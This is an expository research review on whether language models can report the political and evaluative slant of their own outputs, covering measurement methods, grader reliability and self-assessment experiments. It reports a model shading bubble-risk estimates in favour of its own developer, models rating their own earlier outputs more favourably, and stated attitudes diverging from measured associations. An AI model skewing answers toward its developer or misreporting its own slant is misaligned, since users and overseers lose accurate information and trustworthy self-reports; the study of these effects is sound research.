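# Can language models accurately report the evaluative slant of their own outputs?

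## What evaluative slant is, and what counts as reporting it accurately

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, one piece at a time. People ask such models to summarise the news, explain policy disputes, mark essays and recommend products. The resulting text can favour some values, groups or positions over others, openly or not. Its evaluative slant is how strongly it does so and in which direction. An easy way to find out about slant is to ask the model that wrote the text. Any answer the model gives about its text, values or tendencies is a self-report. Checking a self-report requires a reference measurement, which is a measurement of slant made without asking the model that wrote the text.

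A text can lean without containing a false statement. Suppose a city starts charging drivers to enter its centre. (The city and its figures are invented.) After a year, traffic in the centre has fallen by 18%, buses run 9% faster and the air holds 12% less nitrogen dioxide. Shops inside the zone have taken 6% less money, night-shift workers with no bus home have each paid about $1,800, and motoring groups have objected throughout. A resident asks a model whether the charge should stay, and gets this answer:

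> Traffic in the centre is down 18%, buses run 9% faster and the air holds 12% less nitrogen dioxide. Motoring groups still grumble about the fee, but the measurements are there for anyone to read. With results like these, the discussion can move on to the suburbs, where traffic is growing. A decent city owes its children clean air.

Every figure in the answer is right, but the answer is slanted in four ways. Its facts are selective, since it omits the shops and the night workers. Its framing is loaded, because it describes one side as grumbling and the other as having measurements. Its structure is one-sided, because the resident asked whether the charge should stay and the answer treats that as settled instead of weighing the trade-offs. Its last sentence is a moral prescription that no traffic record could support. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political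 Sycophancy in LLMs*, used these four forms as labels for model answers. The forms overlap, but one can occur without another. For example, an answer could include all the facts and still have a one-sided structure if it mentioned the shopkeepers' losses only to dismiss them. Another answer could weigh costs against benefits carefully but leave out half the costs.

Smaller choices can also slant a text. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that was well received and also contained controversial claims. A sentence that ends on the reception leaves a different impression from one that ends on the controversy, even when both use the same words. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) shows two model-written articles under the same headline about a "manic market". The article in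 a socialist journalist's voice presents volatility as the product of a system that puts speculation first, while the one in a capitalist's voice presents it as an opportunity for investors. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which sets out five axes of bias for scoring the company's own models, also notes that an answer can be biased even when its individual facts are correct.

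Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, object to the term "bias" because it implies a distance from neutrality, and political neutrality has no good definition. They prefer to locate a model's positions relative to those of legislators, judges and voters. The objection has merit, because every slant score has a zero point that somebody chose, such as the midpoint of a rating scale or the position of the median voter. Phan and colleagues choose equal treatment of matched subjects from opposing sides, because they hold that a strong opinion is not a bias if its holder applies it evenly. A text may be neutral by one of these standards and slanted by another. Slant can still be measured, but a self-report can be called wrong only if it uses the same zero point as the measurement it is compared with.

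### Three things a model can report

The slant of a given text is the easiest thing to ask a model about, because the evidence is in the text. To judge the answer about the driving charge, a model needs to read well and know what the answer could have mentioned, but it needs no knowledge of itself. Another model or a person could judge the answer from the same material.

No single text can settle a question about the model's general tendency, meaning how its texts lean across many topics and users. Phan and colleagues stress that each rhetorical device they catalogue is defensible on its own and that the pattern shows only in aggregate. Aldahoul and colleagues put bills, court cases and survey questions to 43 models and found that an apparently moderate overall position was the net result of opposing, strongly partisan positions on particular topics. Such a model could truthfully report a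 mild overall lean even though it took few mild positions. Aldahoul and colleagues add that a model's positions depend heavily on the role and wording of the prompt, so a question about "your politics" has no single right answer until the questioner specifies the circumstances.

Last, one can ask which values caused a particular answer. This is a question about how the model would have answered under other conditions. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts in which users who were considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than when it was in OpenAI. A single percentage contains no loaded words or moral advice, so the influence can be detected only by comparing many answers to prompts that differ in the company's name. Even then, one has to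 infer that a value caused the difference.

That case shows why a model might judge a text correctly but fail to identify what caused its slant, because the text contains no sign of the cause. Conversely, a model might correctly report that concern for children's health shaped its answer about the driving charge, yet mistake the answer for a balanced one. Being able to judge single texts also doesn't make a model able to report its general tendencies. If a user requests a socialist article and the model labels the result socialist, the label is correct but is no evidence of how the model writes when nobody asks it to take a side.

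Reports of tendency have their own weakness, because a model can get them roughly right from general knowledge. Its training data contain much discussion of how language models lean, and "slightly left of centre" is a fair guess for many of them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that, for behaviour in general, models' answers about themselves fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as their own. Such a guess may be correct on average but useless for the text at hand. It may also be wrong. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), for several traits, the more strongly a model endorsed a statement, the less it generally showed the corresponding behaviour in test scenarios.

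### Four parts of accuracy

Fu and colleagues used a scale from −10 for a text far to the left to +10 for a text far to the right. A self-report on this scale has the right direction if its sign matches that of the reference measurement. A set of reports ranks texts correctly if the reported scores put them in the same order as the measured scores. The neutral point is in the right place if the model reports zero for all texts that measure zero and for no others. Reports are calibrated if their size matches the measurements, so a text that measures −6 should get a report near −6, not −2. If the model states its confidence, calibration also requires that reports made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

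Self-reports can easily be right on one of these parts and wrong on another. The table gives invented scores for ten texts by one model, with two invented sets of self-reports.

| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference measurement | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Shifted reports | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
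| Halved reports | −3.5 | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |

Start with the shifted reports. The usual measure of association is the Pearson correlation. With x for the reference scores, y for the reports, and x̄ and ȳ for their means, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The reference scores average −2.5 and the shifted reports average +0.5. Text A lies 4.5 below the average in both rows, text B lies 3.5 below in both, and so on up to text J, which lies 4.5 above. All three sums therefore come to 82.5, and r = 82.5 / √(82.5 × 82.5) = 1. The Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to ranks, is also 1, so the model's reports of its own slant are perfect by either measure.

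Yet text E, which leans left by three points, comes out as neutral. Texts F and G lean left and the model reports that they lean right, and text H, which really is neutral, gets a +3. The direction is correct for six texts out of ten. What exposes the fault is the mean signed error, the average of report minus reference:

(1/N) Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ) = 30/10 = +3

The model rates every text three points too far to the right, so it reports a text at −3 as neutral. The error also affects any summary of its reports. These texts lean left by 2.5 points on average, but averaging the reports puts the model slightly right of centre.

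The halved reports also have a correlation of 1 with the reference. They give every lean the right sign and score text H at zero, but they report each lean at half its size. Their neutral point is correct, yet their mean signed error is +1.25, because most of these texts lean left and halving their scores moves them rightward on average. Fitting a straight line, report = a + b × reference, separates the two faults, since a misplaced neutral point changes a and miscalibrated size changes b. The shifted reports give a = 3 and b = 1, and the halved reports give a = 0 and b = 0.5.

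Two raters' scores can correlate strongly even when they differ systematically, a problem well known to people who study rater agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* includes data in which one rater overestimates low values and underestimates high ones relative to the other, much as in the halved reports, yet the Spearman correlation is 0.94. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Judge's Verdict* about language models that score answers. A model's scores could correlate perfectly with those of human raters while always being too harsh or too lenient.

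Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not establish that its answer is accurate, because it can make the same error each time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored the quality of 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet Llama's scores averaged 23.04 points above the mean of nine human raters, and Qwen's averaged 9.54 points above it. The models were scoring quality rather than slant, and their scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings (Pearson correlations of 0.275 and 0.340).

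*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models identify the slant of 12,000 news articles, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right. The commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose "centre" far too often, so their neutral zone included articles that lean either way. The best of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 48% of the labels, where guessing would match a third. Llama 3.1 8B made an error closer to the shifted reports in the table, as its ratings tended to fall to the right of the labels. The three labels are coarse, and the study tested reading rather than self-report, because journalists wrote the articles. Still, a model that cannot recognise centrist writing by other people has no obvious way to recognise it in its own output.

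Which part of accuracy matters depends on the use. If a model's five drafts all lean the same way, an editor needs only a correct ranking by slant to pick the most balanced one. But even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether a particular draft is balanced, so a reader who wants to know that needs to know where the neutral point is.

All four parts compare a report with a measurement, regardless of where the report came from. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the requirement that the description depend causally on the internal state it describes. A report that meets this requirement is grounded, and a report can be accurate without being grounded. For example, if post-training has taught a model to recite that it aims for balance, the report is accurate as long as the model's texts are balanced, but the model would keep reciting it even if they no longer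 were.

### Training, grading and expectedness

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text by people of every persuasion, which is why it can imitate almost any slant on request. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests that self-reports are often poor because standard post-training rewards accurate statements about external facts but not about the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. Researchers use it to plant a disposition in a model, so that they know beforehand what a correct self-report would be.

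A grader is a language model instructed to score texts against written criteria. When the grader also wrote the text, its score is a self-report, and the setting matters. The model can be asked for the score in the conversation where it wrote the text, with the user's original request still visible, or in a fresh conversation where the user supplies the text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often rated the same output more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a fresh conversation. Merely stating who wrote the text had little effect.

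At each step, a language model assigns a probability p to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p summed over the possible tokens, measures how uncertain the next token is. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% give about 0.47 bits. Perplexity measures how unexpected an existing text is to the model. It is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that occurred. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely tokens at every step. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it from tokens to which it gave high probability. A model acting as a grader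 may therefore be responding to familiarity when it has been instructed to judge content.

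## Measuring slant without asking the model that wrote the text

Readers can judge a text's slant without consulting the model that wrote it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 contested political questions to 24 models and had Americans compare the slant of the anonymised answers in pairs. The Polarization Research Lab's announcement, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people. Pairing probably helps, since readers can more easily notice a missing argument when the other answer contains it.

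*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers perceived nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. If only Republicans had seen it, the scores might have reflected the readers' politics more than the texts. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, so the average depends on who is in the sample. Hall's later essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, covers models released by late summer 2025 and reports that Democrats saw a left slant in three of five major models.

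It is less clear what readers react to. One answer in the study, from an Alibaba model, argued that abolishing the death penalty promotes fairness. It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and readers perceived it as left-leaning. They may have been reacting to the omissions or just to the conclusion. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers used words like "complex" and "balance" more often and readers found them less slanted, so perceived slant may depend partly on such words. Hall also warns, in Harrison's account, that a factually wrong answer can seem neutral and a correct one can seem slanted.

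### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a different test, which is whether people on opposite sides of an issue approve of the answer. For a prompt x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the average approval of the two sides, from 0 to 1. First, discard every answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

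y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues took 200 prompts on 20 issues from Reddit posts and collected default answers from five models. GPT 5.4 also wrote one-sided answers, and balanced ones with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of 7,434 Americans rated four answers without knowing where they came from. These are some of the results, averaged over the 20 issues:

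| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | On the frontier (share of issues) | Neutral answer (share of issues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

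Grok's default answers and the balanced answers have the same average gap, 0.01, so a test that measured only overall lean would pass both. Grok's answers fail the approval test because on nearly every issue some other answer won more approval from one side without losing any from the other. The small average also hides large swings between issues, since liberals approved more of Grok's answers on abortion and conservatives more of those on deportation. A refusal may have no slant at all, but few people on either side are likely to approve of it.

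A text could also pass the approval test and still strike readers as partisan. Westwood and colleagues asked about political slant, whereas Stray and colleagues divide people by their position on the issue itself. Positions on the death penalty and labour unions corresponded poorly to the liberal–conservative axis, so supporters and opponents of the death penalty might approve equally of an answer whose arguments most readers associate with one party.

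Approval also differs from what a model would normally report about its text. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answers was 26% lower than their approval of answers arguing their own side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. A model could truthfully report that it had given both sides equal space, but approval scores could not be used to check that report.

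### Counting partisan phrases

Some measurements need no readers. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compiled 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in the US Congress use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 with the opposite pattern, such as "balanced budget". He had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then compared how often each phrase occurred in their text and in each party's speeches. His measure of distance was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of phrase frequencies P and Q, with M as their average, it is

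JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The distance equals 0 if the two sides' phrase frequencies are identical and 1 if they share no phrases. A model's slant score is its distance to the Democrats minus its distance to the Republicans, so the score is negative if the model writes more like a Democrat.

Suppose there were only two phrases, "gun violence" and "balanced budget", and that Democrats used them in the ratio 80:20, Republicans 20:80 and a model 60:40. The model's distance from the Democrats is 0.035 and from the Republicans 0.125, so its score is 0.035 − 0.125 = −0.09.

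Rozado tested conversational models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all of them wrote more like Democrats than Republicans. Models that had only been pretrained leaned the same way, but much less. As a check, he applied the phrase counts to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with the outlets' slant ratings from AllSides, a media-rating organisation.

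That correlation is good evidence that phrase counts put texts in roughly the right order, but it doesn't establish which score is neutral. Rozado points out that Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday language. If ordinary English used the two phrases above in the ratio 60:40, a writer with no lean would also score −0.09. Phrase counts also miss omissions and one-sided structure, so the slanted answer about the driving charge might contain none of the 2,000 phrases.

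### How the prompts affect the score

Reference measurements also depend on the prompts that produced the texts. In June 2026 the Washington Post tested several chatbots on political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave exclusively left-leaning answers 43% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 80% of the time. A replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, got similar results with the same prompts, which limited answers to 30 words. Without the word limit, GPT-5.5's share fell to 62%, and without any of the newspaper's standing instructions it fell to 34%. Leaving out fringe questions, such as whether the US should conquer territory for resources, lowered it to 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8's share fell to zero with the same changes.

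A model that correctly described its behaviour in ordinary conversation would therefore look badly wrong if someone checked its description against the newspaper's figures. The scoring rule also affects the results. When the replication used a stricter rule that accounted for framing, hedging and final recommendations, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers counted as at least somewhat left of centre.

Small changes in a question's wording can reverse a model's answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms switched which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for three closed models. A check on self-report is therefore safest when the model reports on the exact texts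 scored in the reference measurement.

### How well models read slant

Most recent studies, including that replication, use language models to score the texts. The models' reading ability therefore limits the reference measurement, and probably self-report too.

Current models do very well on coarse questions about slant. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Washington Post's 180 labels for whether an answer argued the left's case, the right's or both. Judging how far a text leans is harder. Fu and colleagues averaged the scores of three models from 2025 and 2026 (GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B) and compared them with the mean ratings of three people on 100 answers. The correlation was 0.626, so the models' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ones (0.626²). Fu and colleagues made the test deliberately hard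 by taking the answers from the condition in which the three models agreed least.

High overall agreement can hide topics on which graders disagree. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used two models to score 16,076 answers. Their scores correlated at 0.923 overall but only 0.400 on gun control. On climate change, the models often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus as fact counts as taking a position.

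People can agree on how to grade texts that models find difficult. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, compared graders by weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses. On one half of its human-rated sample, Claude's agreement with human annotators was 0.69, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.81. The other half consisted of the cases on which Claude and a second grader, GLM-4.7, disagreed most. On those cases, Claude's agreement with the annotators dropped to 0.24, while the annotators' agreement with each other was still 0.67. On average, Claude scored 0.30 points below the annotators, and GLM-4.7 scored 0.55 above them.

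Models grading slant can also agree closely with one another and still score a balanced text as left-leaning. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through political role-play scenarios and had GPT-4.1-mini, Grok-4.1 and Claude-3.7-Sonnet score the responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Weighted kappas between the graders were 0.84 to 0.91. The graders also scored three control texts, averaging +50.1 for the left-leaning text, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and +15.5 for the balanced one.

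The problem was visible only because of the controls. Seven of the eight tested models scored between about +25 and +39. If the real centre is +15.5, all seven still lean left, but Claude's score drops from +24.8 to +9.3, and Grok's moves from −7.8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to −23.3. The order of the models stays the same. This correction depends on a single control text, though, which another reader might have called mildly left-leaning.

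Some models also understate strong opinions when they label text. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models from 2023 and 2024 label 280 tweets as for abortion, against it or neither. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against. Zephyr-7B put the share at 27.9%, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both put it at 43.9%, with many of the remaining "against" tweets labelled "neither". Across four kinds of prompt, the closest any model came to the reference share was 53.9%. A model that does this would presumably understate its own strong positions too, much like the halved reports in the earlier table. The evidence comes from one set of tweets and from models far weaker than today's.

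Kotte's work also shows that a total can be right even when many of the individual labels are wrong. In a set of 500 tweets, 43% were hateful and Zephyr labeled 43% as hateful, but it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 harmless ones. A model that reports its average lean correctly may likewise be wrong about many of its texts.

Models sometimes misread text as further from the centre than it is. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Because the direction of error varies between models and tasks, researchers can't apply a standard correction to a model's scores.

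Testing graders against people who know the subject is a better remedy. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*) turned experts' reasoning about news answers into written standards and adjusted a model grader until it reproduced the experts' labels. The experts' agreement on neutrality had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Measured against their consensus, the grader reached an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines the share of its positive labels that were right with the share of true cases it found). Goldfarb and colleagues stress that two models can agree that an answer is balanced when no expert would call it balanced.

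### What survives the dispute over neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that every response to a political topic, including silence, takes some kind of position. It also argues that evaluating neutrality is often impossible in theory, but proposes ways to approximate neutrality. Aldahoul and colleagues reach a similar view because neutrality lacks a good definition. Stray and colleagues respond that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree, and that approval scores can test whether an answer serves that purpose. They limit their definition to disputes about values. On a factual question, approval could reward an answer for being vague about well-established evidence.

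The objection is a serious one for any model that calls its text neutral, but less so for other self-reports. Suppose two people agree on everything except where the centre lies, and the second person's zero is c points along the first person's scale. Every reference score x becomes x − c. If the model's reports fit the line report = a + bx, they also fit

report = (a + bc) + b(x − c)

The slope b and both correlations stay the same, and only the intercept changes. The shifted reports in the earlier table were three points too far to the right, but they would be completely accurate to someone who thinks the true centre lies at −3 on that scale.

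Researchers need a stated standard of neutrality to check a model's claim that "this draft is balanced", but not to check a comparison such as "my second draft leans further left than my first". They can also check consistency without one. If a model calls a text balanced but calls the same text slanted when the parties are swapped, something is wrong with its reports, wherever the centre lies.

Even when graders only rank texts, they need to agree on what they are ranking. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, gave people and models one of three definitions of political bias, based on slant, coverage or framing, and had them rate the same 300 articles from 1 to 6. Changing the definition moved the average rating by at most 0.19 points for people, 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.76 for GPT-4o. A model asked about "slant" and a grader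 told to look for "framing" may disagree because they are answering different questions.

The choice of standard matters more for some models than for others. Readers from both parties, phrase counts and approval scores all put OpenAI's models on the left, although the three studies tested different versions. If one of those models had described its default political answers as balanced, it would have been wrong by the standard applied to it. The results for Grok conflict. Hall's readers in late summer 2025 rated it the most left-leaning of the major models, but the approval gap for Grok 4.1 was close to zero and the PoliticsBench graders put Grok slightly to the right. Changes between versions may explain some of the conflict, but whether Grok would be right to call its answers neutral also depends on the standard used.

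## Tests in which models assess text they wrote

The most direct way to test self-report is to have a model write something, give the text back without the conversation that produced it, and ask the model which way the text leans. Kennedy and colleagues, who produced the two "manic market" articles, did something close to this. They used seven models released in 2024, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The first version of their paper, from March 2025, covered eight models and had no human ratings.

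### Choosing between articles

Each model wrote a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 political topics, and a socialist and a capitalist article on each of 1,048 economic headlines. For every topic, it also wrote what Kennedy and colleagues call the neutral article, with no political instruction. The same model then saw the articles in random order, without the prompts, and answered "Which article do you prefer?" with a number. These are the results for the political topics, with the last column calculated from the three before it.

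| Model | Chose Democratic, out of two | Chose Democratic, out of three | Chose neutral, out of three | Chose Republican, out of three | Democratic share of partisan choices, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 52% | 35% | 32% | 33% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 74% |
| Ministral 8B | 59% | 50% | 28% | 22% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 45% | 34% | 21% | 68% |
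| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 49% | 39% | 12% | 80% |
| GLM-4 9B | 74% | 48% | 37% | 15% | 76% |
| Phi-4 14B | 76% | 44% | 39% | 17% | 72% |

Every model chose the Democratic article more often than the Republican one, but the size of the gap depended on whether the neutral article was also an option. With only two articles to choose from, Llama looked almost balanced, choosing the Democratic one 54% of the time and the Republican one 46%. When the neutral article was added, those shares fell to 49% and 17%, which made Llama look more partisan than Phi. The models' choices were generally less lopsided when the partisan instruction came from a standing instruction, such as "You are a Republican journalist", than when it came from the user's request.

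Kennedy and colleagues asked models which of two articles they preferred and also which was less biased, since a reader can like an article and know that it is partisan. Command R7B mostly preferred the articles it judged less biased, while the two answers matched less closely for Qwen and Ministral. The answers matched better on political topics than on economic ones.

A model that calls its Democratic article the less biased one may be failing to notice a Democratic slant, or it may have written a mild Democratic article and a strident Republican one and judged them correctly. No one outside the experiment rated the political articles, so there is no way to tell which. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that articles from one perspective may appear less biased, and leave the matter open.

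Ten postgraduate researchers labeled about 500 of the economic articles. They read the articles in sets of three, with words such as "capitalism" masked, and had to label one in each set socialist, one capitalist and one neutral. The majority label matched the instruction given to the model 75% of the time, ranging from 63% for Gemma's articles to 87% for Phi's.

The models then tried to pick the neutral article in each set. Their accuracy was between 68% and 85%, and their agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.40 and 0.47. These figures cannot both be measured against the human labels. Guessing gives one match in three, so a model that agreed with people 82% of the time, which is Qwen's accuracy, would have a kappa of

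κ = (0.82 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.73

Qwen's kappa was 0.47. The accuracy figures presumably count matches with the original instruction, and the models picked the same article as people only about 60 to 65% of the time. Even so, they identified the neutral article far more often than they preferred it. In the three-way choice on economic topics, they preferred it 27 to 40% of the time. The article a model prefers is therefore a poor guide to which one it would call balanced.

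The bigger difficulty is that the experiment never tests whether the "neutral" article is neutral. That article is what the model writes when nobody asks it to take a side, which is the kind of text whose slant users would want to know about. People and models only had to find it less slanted than two articles written to take sides, and an article with a slant of −2 would easily pass as neutral beside articles at −7 and +7. So these models can usually tell their ordinary writing from partisan writing they produce on request, but the experiment doesn't establish whether their ordinary writing leans or whether they would notice if it did.

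### Whether self-assessment avoids subjective judges

Kennedy and colleagues present their method as a way to measure bias directly, without relying on outside interpretation. Human judges of slant disagree and are expensive, but a model's assessment of its own text is also an interpretation, and the political bias being measured could affect it.

Suppose a text lies at position w on some outside scale, and the model that wrote it reads texts as if the centre were at z. If it reads without any other error, its self-report is

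report = w − z

If training has shifted both the slant of a model's writing and its judgment of slant in the same direction and by the same amount, the model will always report no slant, however slanted the text is. Without human judges, there would be no way to notice the error.

Some evidence suggests that models treat their own default as the centre. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models told to answer a political questionnaire as a centrist gave nearly the same answers as with no persona, although their default answers placed them on the libertarian left. However, the PoliticsBench graders put a balanced text well to the left of centre, so a model can place the centre differently when reading than when writing.

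Swapping articles between models would help to show whether Phi's preference for Democratic articles comes from how it judges them or how it writes them. If Phi also preferred the Democratic articles written by the other six models, its judging would be the likely cause. If the other six models' preference for Democratic over Republican articles was stronger when Phi had written both, Phi probably writes better or milder articles for Democrats. Kennedy and colleagues report only each model's choices among its own articles.

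In Kennedy and colleagues' 2026 study of news framing, nine models summarised 1,000 articles under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the slant of every summary, including its own. It labelled 64% of its own left-leaning summaries as left and 53% of its right-leaning ones as right. For Grok 4's summaries, the figures were 95% and 83%. Across the nine models, most of the labels that didn't match the instructions were "centre". Gemini may have written milder summaries than Grok, or it may have missed more of the slant in its own summaries than in Grok's. A second grader or a few hundred human labels would have shown which explanation was right, but the study had neither.

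### Stated and measured stereotypes

Research on social stereotypes has compared models' statements with their behavior more systematically. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect associations that people don't declare. Each model filled the two blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" from a shuffled list of five male and five female words. An answer counted as stereotypical if both blanks matched the stereotype. Later the model rated its agreement with the completed sentence, with men matched to career and women to family, on a five-point scale. Answers of "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as stereotypical.

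Averaging the published scores over the six models gives:

| Stereotype | Filled the blanks stereotypically | Agreed with the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 92% | 32% |
| Gender and career or family | 77% | 15% |
| Disability | 73% | 9% |
| Age | 67% | 1% |
| Gender and science or arts | 62% | 5% |
| Race | 36% | 1% |

The two columns aren't on the same scale, because the agreement question offers "neutral" and the blanks leave no way to abstain. A model that picked two words at random would match the stereotype 5/10 × 5/9 = 28% of the time, or 50% of the time if it always took one from each group. The score for race is therefore weak evidence of any stereotype, but chance can't account for 77% and 92%. The high agreement on occupations could reflect accuracy rather than bias, because Zhao and colleagues chose the jobs from US labour statistics, and some jobs are mostly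 done by men.

The rows are in almost the same order in both columns, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. With only six rows that is suggestive at most, but it resembles the halved reports in the earlier table. In both cases the models reported far too little slant, though they reported more where there was more.

Zhao and colleagues call the agreement question self-reflection, but the model never sees its earlier answers and isn't asked how it would fill in the blanks. A person can associate men with careers and still sincerely reject the stereotype, so a model that disagrees with the sentence has not necessarily misreported anything. The gap shows that a model's stated attitudes are a bad guide to its associations, but not whether the model could describe those associations if asked.

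A training experiment in the same paper bears more directly on self-report. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to prefer the more harmless of two answers. Agreement with stereotypes fell almost to zero, but the blank-filling scores stayed within their earlier range. So this kind of post-training can change what a small model states about a stereotype without changing the association, as one would expect if the statement is not grounded in the association. It is less clear that the same happens in large models, because Llama 3.1 405B scored 3% on the agreement question after pretraining alone, but the assistant version averaged 21% in the main comparison.

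### Asking a model to think again

In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model when it is told to check itself for bias. They used four models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). Each model read a description of a person with twelve attributes, such as age (young or old) and race (white or black), and chose whether the description fitted common expectations, contradicted them or could not be evaluated. The researchers then told the model to review its understanding and make sure that it did not rely on stereotypes.

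A model represents each word internally as a long list of numbers, E. Zhang and colleagues used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words to find the direction v that best separates the two kinds, and scored the word "person" in each description by how far it lay in that direction:

u = E · v

If the model treated all groups alike, u would stay the same if "black" replaced "white". The instruction to reflect reduced the variance of u across all descriptions by an average of 73 to 88%, depending on the model.

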